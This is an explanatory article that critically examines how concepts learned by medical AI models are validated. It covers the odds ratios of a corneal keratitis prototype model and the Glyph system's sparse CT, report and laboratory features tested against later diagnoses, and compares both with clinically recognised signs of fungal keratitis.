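Fang and colleagues counted a prototype as present if its highest similarity to the photograph was above 0.5. The model uses the same cutoff to draw a yellow contour around a matching region, so the DOR applies to the pattern that doctors see outlined. But the interface shows only the three prototypes that contribute most to the diagnosis, while the DOR also counts photographs in which the prototype was present but not shown.

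The abstract gives DORs from 3.011 to 35.233. The results section and the supplement give different figures, from 5.40 to 48.11, for 15 of the 40 prototypes: six amoebic, three bacterial, two fungal and four herpes. The study has apparently not appeared in a journal since, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. The table below lists the prototypes for which the researchers named a clinical sign. The last column shows the sensitivity each DOR would imply if the prototype were present in 10% of the photographs without the infection.

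| Prototype | Infection | Named sign | DOR | Published 95% interval | Sensitivity at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P8 | Amoebic | Ring-shaped infiltrate, surface defects | 48.11 | 41.8–55.4 | 84% |
| P2 | Amoebic | Ring-shaped infiltrate | 43.51 | 37.8–50.1 | 83% |
| P7 | Amoebic | Ring-shaped infiltrate | 17.34 | 15.1–19.9 | 66% |
| P25 or P28 | Fungal | White infiltrate with feathery borders | 13.40 | 11.7–15.4 | 60% |
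| P35 | Herpes simplex | New blood vessels | 7.33 | 6.0–9.0 | 45% |
| P19 | Bacterial | Severe redness | 5.40 | 4.0–7.4 | 38% |

The fungal row has two labels because the paper's text lists the DOR of 13.40 for P25, the prototype with feathery borders, while the supplementary table lists it for P28 and omits P25. The DOR may therefore not belong to the prototype with feathery borders.

At the same false positive rate, the ends of the range in the abstract would correspond to sensitivities of 25% and 80%. These figures are only illustrations, because the study doesn't publish the four counts behind any of its DORs. A prototype with a DOR of 48 could also be present in about half of the amoebic photographs and 2% of the others.

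Even a prototype with a DOR of 48 can produce many errors when the infection is rare. If P8 had a false positive rate of 10%, it would be present in about 74 of the 88 amoebic photographs and 108 of the 1,083 others, so fewer than half of the photographs containing it would show an amoebic infection.

The researchers matched P2, P7 and P8 to the same sign, a ring-shaped infiltrate, but the three prototypes' DORs range from 17 to 48. Each DOR therefore describes one prototype at one threshold rather than the sign itself. A doctor who looked for rings in the same photographs could get a different figure.

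### How precise are the figures?

The published intervals are too narrow for the number of photographs. P8's interval implies a standard error of 0.072 for the logarithm of the DOR. With 88 amoebic photographs, the standard error is smallest when the prototype is present in exactly half of them, and even then it cannot be lower than this:

√(1/44 + 1/44) = 0.213

A standard error of 0.072 would require at least 766 amoebic photographs, but the study's five datasets contain 480 in total, including the training data. The researchers may have counted each photograph several times, for example once for each of several trained versions of the model, but the study doesn't include enough detail to tell.

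With a standard error of 0.213, the interval for P8 would run from 32 to 73. This treats each photograph as independent, and the study mentions no correction for repeated images of the same patient. If the figure of 161 patients is right, there are about 7.3 photographs per patient. If photographs of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 4.1, and the interval widens to between 21 and 113. The association with amoebic infection would still be strong after this correction, but the figure of 48 would be very imprecise.

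The evidence for the bacterial prototypes is weaker. P15 has a DOR of 5.55 with a published interval from 2.5 to 12.4, and the same design effect would widen that interval to between 1.1 and 28. For P11, the published interval is already 0.5 to 61, with a p-value of 0.23. A prototype present in one bacterial photograph and two non-bacterial ones would give almost the same result. Fang and colleagues nevertheless list P11 among the prototypes their model learned for bacterial keratitis.

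The researchers compared all 40 prototypes with nine diagnoses (the four infections and five other categories), which makes 360 tests. About 18 would be significant by chance at the 0.05 level they used, and they report no correction. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.00014. The supplementary table lists 14 of its 15 p-values as 0.00, so readers can't check them directly against that threshold. The amoebic and herpes prototypes would probably meet it after allowing for repeated images, because their DORs are large for the number of photographs, but P15 would not.

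### What the prototypes were compared with

An easy comparison group can inflate a DOR, as the healthy eyes did in the earlier example. The published DORs compare photographs of each infection with all the other photographs in the set. For bacterial keratitis, the comparison group consists of 379 photographs of other infections and 700 of eyes with none of the four infections, including the 146 with no obvious abnormality.

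The prototype for severe redness, P19, shows why this is a problem. Suppose redness of this kind appears in 70% of infected eyes, whatever the organism, and in 10% of the other eyes. Among the 1,079 photographs without bacterial keratitis, it would appear in about 335:

0.70 × 379 + 0.10 × 700 = 335

DOR = (0.70 / 0.30) / (335 / 744) = 5.2

This is almost the published figure of 5.40, even though the sign can't distinguish bacterial infections from the other three. Against those three alone, its DOR would be 1. The rates are invented, but Fang and colleagues note that redness is linked to both bacterial and fungal keratitis.

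It is less plausible that the amoebic prototypes are also detecting infection in general, because the training photographs showed only infected eyes and the model had to learn differences between infections to classify them. But the uninfected eyes could still raise the DOR of a prototype that distinguishes infections only moderately well. Even a pattern equally common in all four infections would have a DOR of about 33 for amoebic keratitis if it were present in 95% of infected eyes and 5% of uninfected eyes.

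The researchers could settle this by recalculating the DORs on the 471 photographs of infections. They also have a more suitable dataset from another branch of the hospital, with 138 photographs of 120 patients, all with one of the four infections. Almost every patient has only one photograph, which would also mostly remove the problem of repeated images. The intervals would be wide because only 26 photographs show amoebic infections. The DORs might also be lower, since the model's area under the ROC curve falls from 0.836 in the prospective group to 0.770 in this one.

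### Prototypes trained on the diagnosis

Prototypes trained on disease labels have an advantage in this kind of test. The model is trained to make fungal prototypes similar to photographs of fungal infections and dissimilar to other photographs, and the DOR measures how well it does this.

Two extra terms in the training loss act directly on the similarities. The first rewards a higher similarity between a photograph and the least similar of the ten prototypes for its own infection. The second penalises the photograph's highest similarity to any prototype for a different infection. Both have small weights, but they change the similarities in the same direction as the main loss. The first also encourages all ten prototypes to be similar to every photograph of their infection, which makes it harder for one to represent rings and another surface defects.

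A high DOR in new patients therefore partly reflects how well the classifier works. A prototype that responded to the overall look of an amoebic infection, including features that doctors have no name for, could have the same DOR as one that detected only rings. The contour on the screen would not necessarily reveal the difference.

The four herpes prototypes may be an example of such overlap. Their DORs are nearly identical, between 7.33 and 7.97, with intervals of similar width. They could represent four separate signs, or they could be four versions of one detector that respond to the same photographs. Counting how often they occur together would help distinguish these possibilities, as would a logistic regression that included all four, since a redundant prototype would add little predictive value beyond the others.

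The DORs are still useful despite the circularity. All 40 prototypes had the same kind of training, but the table reports DORs for only 15, and those for the bacterial prototypes are low, so the training did not guarantee a strong association in new patients. Someone deciding whether to trust a highlighted region would want to know that P8 is associated with amoebic infections and that P11 may have no association at all.

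Fang and colleagues also used the DORs to adjust the model, to reduce the influence of prototypes that also respond to other diseases. They multiplied each prototype's weight by the logarithm of its DOR for its own infection, divided by the sum of the logarithms of its DORs for all other diagnoses. As printed, the formula is unstable, because a DOR below 1 has a negative logarithm and the sum could be close to zero or negative. Because the adjustment used data from the prospective patients, any accuracy measured on them with the adjusted weights would be too favourable. It is unclear whether the published accuracy for this group used the adjusted or the original weights.

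### What the odds ratios need beside them

A DOR of 13 or 48 is hard to interpret without the DORs of other detectors on the same photographs. The most obvious comparison is the whole model's DOR for each infection. If that were 50 for amoebic keratitis, P8 alone would separate the photographs almost as well as the full model, and would probably be a detector for the disease as a whole. P8 would more likely be one useful sign among several if the model's DOR were 500.

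The study doesn't report these figures, but its results allow a rough estimate. In the test with ophthalmologists, the model alone had a sensitivity of 60.6% and a specificity of 86.7%, which give a DOR of about 10. Because the sensitivity and specificity are averages, this DOR can't serve as a baseline for amoebic keratitis, whose prototypes have much higher DORs than those for the other infections.

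Results from other studies are even less comparable. The University of Birmingham's *AI eye to eye with ophthalmologists in diagnosing corneal infections, study finds* describes a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which deep-learning models had a sensitivity of 89.2% and a specificity of 93.2% for infectious keratitis. Those figures would give a DOR of about 113, but detecting an infection is a different task from identifying the organism.

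A second baseline would use random prototypes. Researchers could take a random position from the grid of a random amoebic training photograph, use its 2,048 numbers as a prototype, and calculate its DOR in the prospective patients. Repeating this a thousand times would show what DOR to expect from an arbitrary piece of an amoebic photograph. If many random prototypes reached a DOR of 40, P8's figure would mostly reflect how training had organised the grid by diagnosis. For a fair comparison, each prototype would need its own threshold, chosen in other patients to give the same false positive rate, because a similarity of 0.5 may be common for one prototype and rare for another.

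Researchers could repeat the test with the version of ResNet50 that this model started from, which was trained only on everyday photographs. Any association that remained would not be a result of training on the keratitis labels.

It is also useful to know how well one could do without looking at the eye. The patients that Wang and colleagues studied provide a striking example:

| | Fungal | Bacterial |
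|---|---|---|
| India | 961 | 211 |
| United States | 87 | 386 |

If "the patient is in India" were a concept, its DOR for fungal infection would be 20.2, higher than that of any fungal prototype in the table from Hangzhou. But it would be useless within either country, because it would have the same value for every patient there. The prospective patients in Hangzhou all came to one hospital, so country can't explain those DORs. However, the hospital used two types of slit-lamp microscope, and a table of diagnosis by microscope would help show whether microscope type could explain them.

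Later keratitis models have used more data. *Deep learning for multi-type infectious keratitis diagnosis* introduced DeepIK, a model built with 23,055 photographs from 12 centres. It had areas under the ROC curve above 0.96 in internal, external and prospective tests. These tests measured the accuracy of DeepIK's complete diagnoses, but even high accuracy doesn't show whether any single pattern inside the model tracks an infection.

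### Doctors who could reject a prototype

Fang and colleagues also tested their prototypes with 12 ophthalmologists, six with less than five years' experience and six with more. None had helped to establish the reference diagnoses. Each first diagnosed 140 photographs unaided, choosing among the four infections, another corneal disease and no abnormality. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with the model's prediction, its three most influential prototypes, and similar regions from the training photographs.

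If a highlighted region didn't look like the training examples, the ophthalmologist could reject that prototype. The model then removed the prototype's contribution and recalculated the probabilities. The ophthalmologist could repeat this until their diagnosis and the model's matched.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.6% | 86.7% | – |
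| Junior doctors alone | 40.2% | 82.3% | 0.21 |
| Junior doctors with model | 57.5% | 85.4% | 0.53 |
| Senior doctors alone | 65.1% | 90.3% | 0.49 |
| Senior doctors with model | 67.5% | 90.4% | 0.63 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between readers, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

The junior doctors improved a great deal but still did slightly worse than the model alone. Their average sensitivity would have been higher if they had ignored the prototypes and copied the model's answers. The senior doctors did better than the model both before and after seeing its output, and their 2.3-percentage-point improvement in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

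The study reports p < 0.01 for the junior doctors' gain in sensitivity, using a paired Wilcoxon test. With six pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is about 0.03. The researchers may have counted each doctor several times, for example once for each infection, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

The design can't separate the effect of the prototypes from that of the prediction, because the doctors saw both. A third round with only the prediction would have helped, preferably with different photographs or after a long interval, since the doctors had already seen each image once. The increase in agreement doesn't settle the question either, because twelve people who receive the same advice will tend to give more similar answers even when the advice is wrong.

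Letting doctors reject prototypes is still valuable because it records whether they think the highlighted region resembles the examples that are supposed to explain it, which the DOR doesn't measure. The study doesn't report which prototypes the doctors rejected or how often. With those records, researchers could calculate each DOR twice, once for all regions above the similarity threshold and once for only the regions that doctors accepted. If P8's DOR stayed high among the accepted regions, researchers would have better reason to attribute it to the pattern in the examples. If it fell sharply, much of the association with amoebic infection would have come from the rejected matches.

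## Sparse features tested against diseases diagnosed years later

A model learned the keratitis prototypes from the diagnoses, and their DORs were calculated from patients at one hospital. In November 2026, Holland and colleagues published Glyph, a system that tests sparse features from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory values against later diagnoses. Its features were not learned from the diagnoses, and its data came from 41,628 patients at several US hospitals.

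Holland and colleagues label the features I for imaging, R for reports and L for laboratory values. Only the imaging features, which come from CT scans, are visual concepts, because a report already contains what a radiologist recognised and a blood test involves no image.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Glyph's imaging features start from Merlin, a network for CT scans that Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Merlin* (2024). It turns a whole scan into a list of 2,048 numbers, known as an embedding. Each number usually reflects a mixture of findings, so none can serve as a concept. The sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a sum of patterns, only a few of which may contribute to any one scan:

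scores: *z* = *x* *W*_enc + *b*_enc

selection: keep the 40 highest scores in *z* and set the others to zero

reconstruction: *x̂* = *z* *W*_dec + *b*_dec

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

Here *x* is the embedding, rescaled so that each number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The encoder gives each of 8,192 features a score. Each row of *W*_dec holds one feature's pattern. The decoder multiplies each pattern by its feature's score and adds the results together. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the loss, which is the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. Because the autoencoder can use only 40 patterns per scan, it rebuilds embeddings best if each pattern captures something that recurs across patients, such as fluid in the abdomen.

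Other sparse autoencoders have no fixed limit. The one in *SCALE* (2026), which analyses slides of cancer tissue, adds a penalty on total activation instead:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × Σ*z*

A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active.

Glyph uses a variant called a Matryoshka autoencoder. It calculates the reconstruction loss using the first 128, 512 and 2,048 features and then all 8,192, and averages the four results. Because the first 128 features must rebuild the embedding reasonably well by themselves, they tend to capture broad patterns, while later features tend to add detail. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) observed this ordering in CT and MRI slices in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. With one of their two image networks, the median feature was active in about 40,000 images at the broadest level and 1,200 at the finest.

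Many of the 8,192 possible features are never used. Glyph has 343 imaging features, 3,315 report features and 627 laboratory features, or 4,285 in total. Each scan has 40 active features, so the average imaging feature is active in about 12% of scans. The average report feature is active in about 1% of reports.

The 343 imaging features account for more than 90% of the embedding's variance and predict later diseases about as well as the full embedding does, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.73 for both. Predictive accuracy is the more important check, because a good reconstruction alone doesn't show that the features are meaningful. Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on the embeddings of a network with random weights, and some explained up to 91.5% of the variance. Their features still identified anatomy poorly, with an area under the curve of at most 0.65, compared with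 about 0.91 for the full embeddings of the trained networks.

A second training run may also produce different features. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* that only 21% of the features from a health-record model reappeared when they changed the random starting point. Holland and colleagues trained one autoencoder per data type and kept it fixed, so their replications test whether the same feature tracks disease in new patients, but not whether another autoencoder would produce that feature.

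### Features learned without the outcomes

The autoencoder's loss contains no diagnosis, so an association between a feature and later heart attacks can't simply reflect how well the training worked, as it can with a prototype. But the imaging features are not completely independent of diagnoses, because Blankemeier and colleagues trained Merlin to match scans with their radiology reports and to predict the diagnosis codes from the hospital visit that included the scan. Their 15,331 training scans appear to be the ones that Holland and colleagues used for discovery, since the hospital, the dates and the sizes of all three data splits match. Training therefore rewarded Merlin for learning what cirrhosis or heart failure looks like on a scan, and these conditions make other diagnoses more likely later.

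This link is still much weaker than the one for prototypes. Holland and colleagues excluded patients who already had the disease, so at the time of the scan, patients who later developed it had the same training label for it as those who did not. Blankemeier and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of Merlin's training came from the reports and little from the codes.

### 604,185 pairs of features and diseases

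Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Holland and colleagues grouped 16,553 of these codes into 1,692 conditions, of which 1,278 had enough data. They ranked these by how well the embeddings predicted them in a separate part of the discovery data, took the top 150, and removed nine that did not describe a disease. Associations were therefore likely for the remaining 141 outcomes.

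For each outcome, a scan counts as a case if the first code for the disease appeared one to four years later. It counts as a control if the patient had no such code and at least four years of follow-up. All other scans are left out. For heart attacks, this gave 512 cases and 6,012 controls, and excluded 8,807 scans.

The researchers calculated an odds ratio per standard deviation for each of the 604,185 pairs of a feature and an outcome, without adjusting for age or any other variable. They kept pairs with an odds ratio above 1 and a p-value below the Bonferroni threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸.

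| | Imaging | Reports | Laboratory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 343 | 3,315 | 627 | 4,285 |
| Pairs tested | 48,363 | 467,415 | 88,407 | 604,185 |
| Significant associations | 2,251 | 858 | 1,354 | 4,463 |
| Share of pairs | 4.65% | 0.18% | 1.53% | 0.74% |

The significant associations involve 397 features, which Holland and colleagues call high-risk concepts. Imaging features account for half of the associations but make up only 8% of the features. Report features are much rarer, which keeps their odds ratios per standard deviation low and makes such a strict threshold hard to pass, so the difference doesn't mean that scans contain more information about future disease than reports do.

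The rule for controls creates a less obvious problem. A patient who dies two years after the scan without the diagnosis is neither a case nor a control. Suppose that 1,000 patients have ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and 9,000 do not, and that 5% of each group develop some unrelated disease. Of the patients who don't develop it, half of those with ascites die within four years, compared with 10% of the others. The analysis would then include 50 cases and 475 controls with ascites, and 450 cases and 7,695 controls without it:

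odds ratio = (50 × 7,695) / (450 × 475) = 1.8

Ascites would seem to predict an unrelated disease because the controls include only people who survived. The numbers are invented, but any concept that marks severe illness could become associated with many outcomes in this way.

### Replication at other hospitals

The researchers then applied the same autoencoders to three groups of patients whose data had not been used in discovery. They counted an association as replicated if its odds ratio was again above 1 and it was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate.

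| Group | Patients | Scans | Associations retested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Stanford patients | 3,667 | 5,137 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 25,803 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 14,199 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

The Mayo Clinic figure covers only imaging and report features because most patients there had no laboratory results on record. An unrelated pair would pass this test less than 2% of the time, so chance can't explain these rates.

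Holland and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the community hospital to its size. But the follow-up rule excluded about 89% of the hospital's scans for a typical outcome. For heart attacks, 2,830 scans remained, only somewhat more than the 2,171 from the other Stanford patients. The number of cases differed more, at 788 against 142. Many patients at the community hospital probably did not have four years of records there, so those who could serve as controls may be unusual.

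The lack of a correction for repeat scans matters most at the Mayo Clinic, which has 2.3 scans per patient. If scans from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors there should be about 29% larger. Some of the 1,701 replications would probably not hold after that correction.

One recognised sign is aortic atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the wall of the body's main artery. Calcium in these deposits shows up brightly on CT. Feature I26, which Holland and colleagues matched to this sign, was associated with 21 of the 28 cardiovascular outcomes and seven neurocognitive outcomes in the discovery data. Including two similar imaging features, for aortic calcification and for atherosclerosis in the abdomen and pelvis, raised the cardiovascular total to 23.

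The associations of these three features replicated 96.1% of the time in other Stanford patients, 98.7% at the community hospital and 93.4% at the Mayo Clinic. For the equivalent features from radiology reports, the rates were 89.6%, 97.9% and 70.8%. The large gap at the Mayo Clinic may mean that calcified arteries look much the same everywhere but radiologists describe them differently.

Consistent replication still doesn't show that the arteries matter, because older people have more arterial calcium and more heart attacks at every hospital. An association that reflected only age would replicate just as well.

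### Adjustment by double machine learning

Ascites raises the same difficulty. Cirrhosis can cause ascites and also raises the risk of liver cancer, so patients with ascites will develop liver cancer more often even if ascites adds no information about their risk beyond the cirrhosis itself. Researchers need to know whether ascites still predicts cancer among patients whose livers are equally diseased.

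Holland and colleagues used double machine learning, a method that Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*. It allows flexible algorithms to model the confounders and still gives a valid confidence interval for the effect of interest. For one feature and one outcome, the steps are:

1. Choose the confounders, *W*. These are age, sex, body mass index, alcohol use, smoking and race, along with up to ten other features that are strongly associated with the outcome. Report features can't serve as confounders for imaging features, because both describe the same scan.
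2. Divide the scans into five parts. Fit the models in the next two steps on four parts and apply them to the fifth, then rotate until every scan has predictions from models that did not see it.
3. Estimate each patient's baseline log-odds of disease from the confounders, *r*(*W*).
4. Predict the feature's activation *T* from the confounders, and subtract the prediction *m*(*W*) from the actual value. The remainder, *T̃* = *T* − *m*(*W*), is the part of the activation that the confounders can't explain.
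5. Find the value of *θ* that solves this equation, where *Y* is 1 for cases and 0 for controls, and *σ* converts log-odds into a probability:

Σ (*Y* − *σ*(*θT* + *r*(*W*))) × *T̃* = 0

The adjusted odds ratio per standard deviation is e^*θ*.

Suppose I26 has an activation of 2.0 in a 70-year-old smoker, and the confounders predict 1.2. The remainder is 0.8, so this patient's aorta looks worse than expected for someone of that age and history. If patients like this have heart attacks more often than their baseline risk implies, *θ* will be above zero. Otherwise it will be close to zero, even if the unadjusted association was strong.

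*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) names two essential ingredients. The first is an orthogonal equation, used in step 5, which means that small errors in the two predictions have little effect on *θ*. The second is cross-fitting, the rotation in step 2, which limits the bias from overfitting. Yes-or-no outcomes complicate the method because log-odds and probabilities are not proportional, so Glyph uses a version from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Logistic Partially Linear Model* (2020), with a second round of cross-fitting inside the first.

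Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) survived adjustment in the discovery data. At the Mayo Clinic, 643 of 3,109 did (20.7%). The imaging features varied widely:

| Imaging feature | Associations before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I21: ascites | 68 | 14 | 79% |
| I25: ascites, general swelling or fluid around the lungs | 62 | 11 | 82% |
| I65: enlarged spleen | 48 | 30 | 38% |
| I87: no clear name | 96 | 52 | 46% |

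Only one of the ten associations between ascites and liver disease remained once the confounders included signs of cirrhosis. For I26, 11 of 21 cardiovascular associations and four of seven neurocognitive ones remained, so age and smoking explain only some of what it predicts. For five combined imaging features for atherosclerosis and calcification, the odds ratio for dementia fell from 2.28 to 1.41 but remained significant. For seven equivalent report features, it fell from 1.61 to 0.93.

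Holland and colleagues excluded from the confounders any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or higher, to avoid adjusting for the same finding twice or for a consequence of it. They chose this limit by inspecting examples and acknowledge that the results are sensitive to it.

For I26, the adjustment included closely related features with correlations of 0.31 to 0.34, which could remove part of a real effect. For the enlarged spleen, it left out the liver disease that often causes the enlargement, which had a correlation of 0.46, so some of the 30 surviving associations may be due to the liver disease. The association between an enlarged spleen and liver cancer weakened in a separate analysis that adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings.

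An association can also lose statistical significance because its estimate becomes less precise. After adjustment, the report feature for cirrhosis still had an odds ratio of 2.35 for portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver) in other Stanford patients, but the p-value was 0.14. The count of associations that remain significant after adjustment excludes this one, just as it would if the odds ratio had fallen to 1.

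### I87, a risk marker without a name

I87, the imaging feature with the most associations, does not match any known sign. It was associated with 96 of the 141 outcomes, across all 11 disease groups. Of these associations, 91 replicated in other Stanford patients, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic. I87 also had the most associations after adjustment, including all eight with respiratory diseases.

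Holland and colleagues had a language model propose a description of each high-risk feature by comparing the records of patients with high and zero activation. They then tested whether the description could pick out the right patients in new data. The descriptions of 52.5% of the imaging features passed. The best available description of feature I87 is an uncharacterised pattern around the liver and bile ducts. I87 correlates most strongly with earlier removal of the gallbladder, and more weakly with cirrhosis, portal hypertension and liver transplants.

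To find where the feature responds, the researchers covered small cubes within 15 scans and measured how much its activation fell. The important regions were the portal and splenic veins, the spleen, the liver and the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine). They also divided patients by the known findings, singly and in combination, and found that I87 still predicted heart attacks within several groups. They suggest that Merlin may have learned an unrecognised sign of disease throughout the body.

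That is possible, but the evidence also fits less interesting explanations. I87 may mix several signs of poor health, which would give it many associations and make it hard to name. It might also reflect how the contrast dye had spread at the time of the scan. The brightness of the veins, spleen and liver depends on the timing of the scan and on the patient's circulation, and a weak heart slows the dye. Comparing I87 across scans of the same patient taken at different delays after the injection would help test the second explanation.

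Excluding patients who died is another concern for a feature linked to so many diseases. One analysis partly addresses this by counting each patient until death or the end of follow-up. In that analysis, the share of patients who remained free of an event over time was lower among those with higher I87 activation. The total of 96 also exaggerates the feature's breadth, because many outcomes overlap. For example, chronic kidney disease appears as a general diagnosis, as separate stages and as part of a combined category.

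I87 has much better evidence of clinical validity than most named concepts, even though it isn't recognisable. A doctor who saw it on a screen could reasonably treat it as a warning, but would not know what to look for in the scan or what to treat.

### Comparison with published risk markers

Holland and colleagues also compared Glyph with published markers, such as low albumin in the blood. An AI agent screened 342,647 papers on 21 of the outcomes, and the researchers reconstructed 411 markers from them. Models with these markers had an average area under the curve of 0.749 in new patients. Adding ten Glyph features per outcome raised the average to 0.774.

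Glyph's top ten features per outcome also replicated more often than the top ten published markers (64.8% vs. 41.2%) and had a higher median odds ratio after adjustment for age, sex and race (1.31 vs. 1.16). The difference in odds ratios is hard to interpret because some published markers are yes-or-no rules, and an odds ratio per standard deviation understates the association for any rule that few patients meet.

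The comparison also combines all three kinds of feature, so the gain can't be attributed to images alone. For example, adding Glyph features raised the area under the curve for one form of heart failure from 0.824 to 0.854, but the new markers included three laboratory features as well as I87 and the enlarged spleen. Prediction of dementia did not improve (0.871 before and 0.870 after), although the atherosclerosis features were associated with dementia after adjustment. A real association can fail to improve a prediction that already uses age and established markers.

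### Diagnosis codes as the reference standard

A diagnosis code shows that someone recorded a disease, which depends on the hospital as well as the patient. In the discovery data, 341 of 7,126 eligible scans preceded a first code for stage III chronic kidney disease. At the Mayo Clinic, only 4 of 6,372 did, although 185 scans there preceded a first code for chronic kidney failure in general. Stage III disease can hardly have been that rare among Mayo patients, so staff there must have recorded it in some other way. Three other outcomes had no cases at the Mayo Clinic, so no association with them could have replicated there.

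Of the 32 associations for a report feature that represents metastatic cancer, 25 replicated in other Stanford patients and 26 at the community hospital, but none did at the Mayo Clinic. Coding differences may also explain this result, so part of the Mayo Clinic's lower overall replication rate may come from the reference standard rather than from the features.

When a hospital enters a code late, the scan may show an existing disease rather than an early sign of one. The one-year gap makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some of the 141 outcomes are not new diseases. The category "acquired absence of organs" (770 cases) records that a patient has lost an organ, often through surgery. A scan that shows a tumour could predict that code because a surgeon later removed the tumour.

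Codes can also make a general sign of age or frailty look relevant to almost any condition. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, fitted a predictor for each of 221 conditions from patients' records and looked for the phrase from radiology reports that best matched each predictor. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries was the best match for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. When Wu and colleagues allowed only findings that clinicians considered relevant, accuracy across 86 conditions was no lower (0.751, against 0.741 without the restriction). The irrelevant findings were therefore not needed for accuracy, but fitting the predictors to codes had not excluded them.

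All the patients in Glyph had a reason for an abdominal CT scan. In the Merlin dataset, which appears to cover the same Stanford group, 37% were inpatients and 35% came through the emergency department. A feature that separates very ill people from moderately ill ones could perform differently when screening healthy people. Holland and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis in broader populations.

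### Sparse features in cancer studies

Two other recent studies use sparse autoencoders to relate images to patients' later outcomes, but neither tests each feature against those outcomes. Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, studied tissue slides from 720 people with an aggressive brain tumour. They trained a model to distinguish patients who died within 180 days from those who lived at least 360, and it reached an area under the curve of 0.67. They then used a sparse autoencoder, trained on 1,878 slides from other collections, to sort the parts of the slides that most influenced the model's predictions into visual patterns.

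Three neuropathologists grouped these patterns into seven types. Some were established signs of a poor or good prognosis. Others were unexpected, and Redlich and colleagues suspect that differences in surgery may explain them. Patients predicted to die sooner had a higher risk of death after adjustment for known factors (hazard ratio 1.47). But this figure applies to the model's overall prediction, so it can't show which of the seven types are linked to survival.

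*Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a mammogram model with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. It ranks the features by Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. A high-ranking feature raises the model's estimate of breast cancer risk. Testing whether women with that feature develop cancer more often would require follow-up data and a comparison like the one in Glyph.

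## Do the concepts match signs that doctors recognise?

Ophthalmologists have tested signs of corneal infection much as researchers now test learned concepts, by counting how often each sign appears in infections with a confirmed cause. The resulting odds ratios indicate roughly how large a concept's DOR should be if it matches a known sign.

### Odds ratios for the signs of fungal keratitis

Thomas, Leck and Myatt (2005), in *Characteristic clinical features as an aid to the diagnosis of suppurative keratitis*, examined patients in India and compared the clinical signs with laboratory results from corneal scrapings. Serrated margins, raised slough, a dry texture, satellite lesions and any colour other than yellow were more common in fungal infections than in bacterial ones. When they analysed the signs together in one regression, only serrated margins, raised slough and colour remained independently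 associated with fungal infection. Leck and colleagues still recommend an algorithm based on these data for clinics that have no laboratory.

Hoffman, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Microbial Keratitis in Nepal*, did a similar study of 642 patients at an eye hospital. They recorded the signs at the slit lamp and established the cause by microscopy, culture and confocal microscopy. The table gives their results, and its last column gives the adjusted odds ratios they quote from the earlier study.

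| Sign | Fungal infections | Other ulcers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Adjusted, Nepal | Adjusted, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrated margins | 94% | 56% | 13.1 (7.6–22.4) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Raised slough | 83% | 42% | 6.6 (4.2–10.2) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Satellite lesions | 40% | 22% | 2.3 (1.4–3.9) | Not retained | Not retained |

Serrated margins have a high odds ratio mainly because almost every fungal ulcer in Nepal had them. More than half of the other ulcers had them too, so their absence is more informative than their presence. About 84% of these patients had a fungal infection. The probability of fungal infection rose only to 90% with a serrated margin, but fell to 40% without one.

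The adjusted odds ratios in Nepal are about twice those in India. Some of the gap could be chance, because the intervals overlap. The studies also differed in their fungi and their comparison groups. Half of the fungi that Hoffman and colleagues cultured were dematiaceous (darkly pigmented) species, which were more likely than other causes to produce serrated margins and raised slough. Thomas and colleagues compared fungal infections with bacterial ones, whereas 77 of the 110 non-fungal patients in Nepal had no identified cause. Any undetected fungal infections among those 77 would have lowered Nepal's odds ratios.

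The odds ratio depends on the comparison group, even within one hospital. *Epidemiology, risk factors, and clinical outcomes in severe microbial keratitis* (2018) reports feathery margins in 134 of 191 fungal ulcers in South India, 5 of 19 bacterial ulcers and 2 of 18 amoebic ulcers. These counts give an odds ratio for fungal infection of 6.6 against bacterial ulcers and 18.8 against amoebic ulcers. The study's regression, which compared fungal ulcers with all others, gives a lower figure of 4.5, perhaps because it adjusted for other features or included ulcers with mixed or unknown causes.

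### Comparing a concept with a sign

The fungal prototype's DOR of 13.4 in Hangzhou is not directly comparable with the equal DOR for serrated margins in Nepal, because the comparison groups differed. Most of the Hangzhou photographs without fungal infection showed none of the four infections, while everyone in Nepal had an ulcer. A sign that doctors marked by eye would probably have had a higher DOR in Hangzhou than in Nepal.

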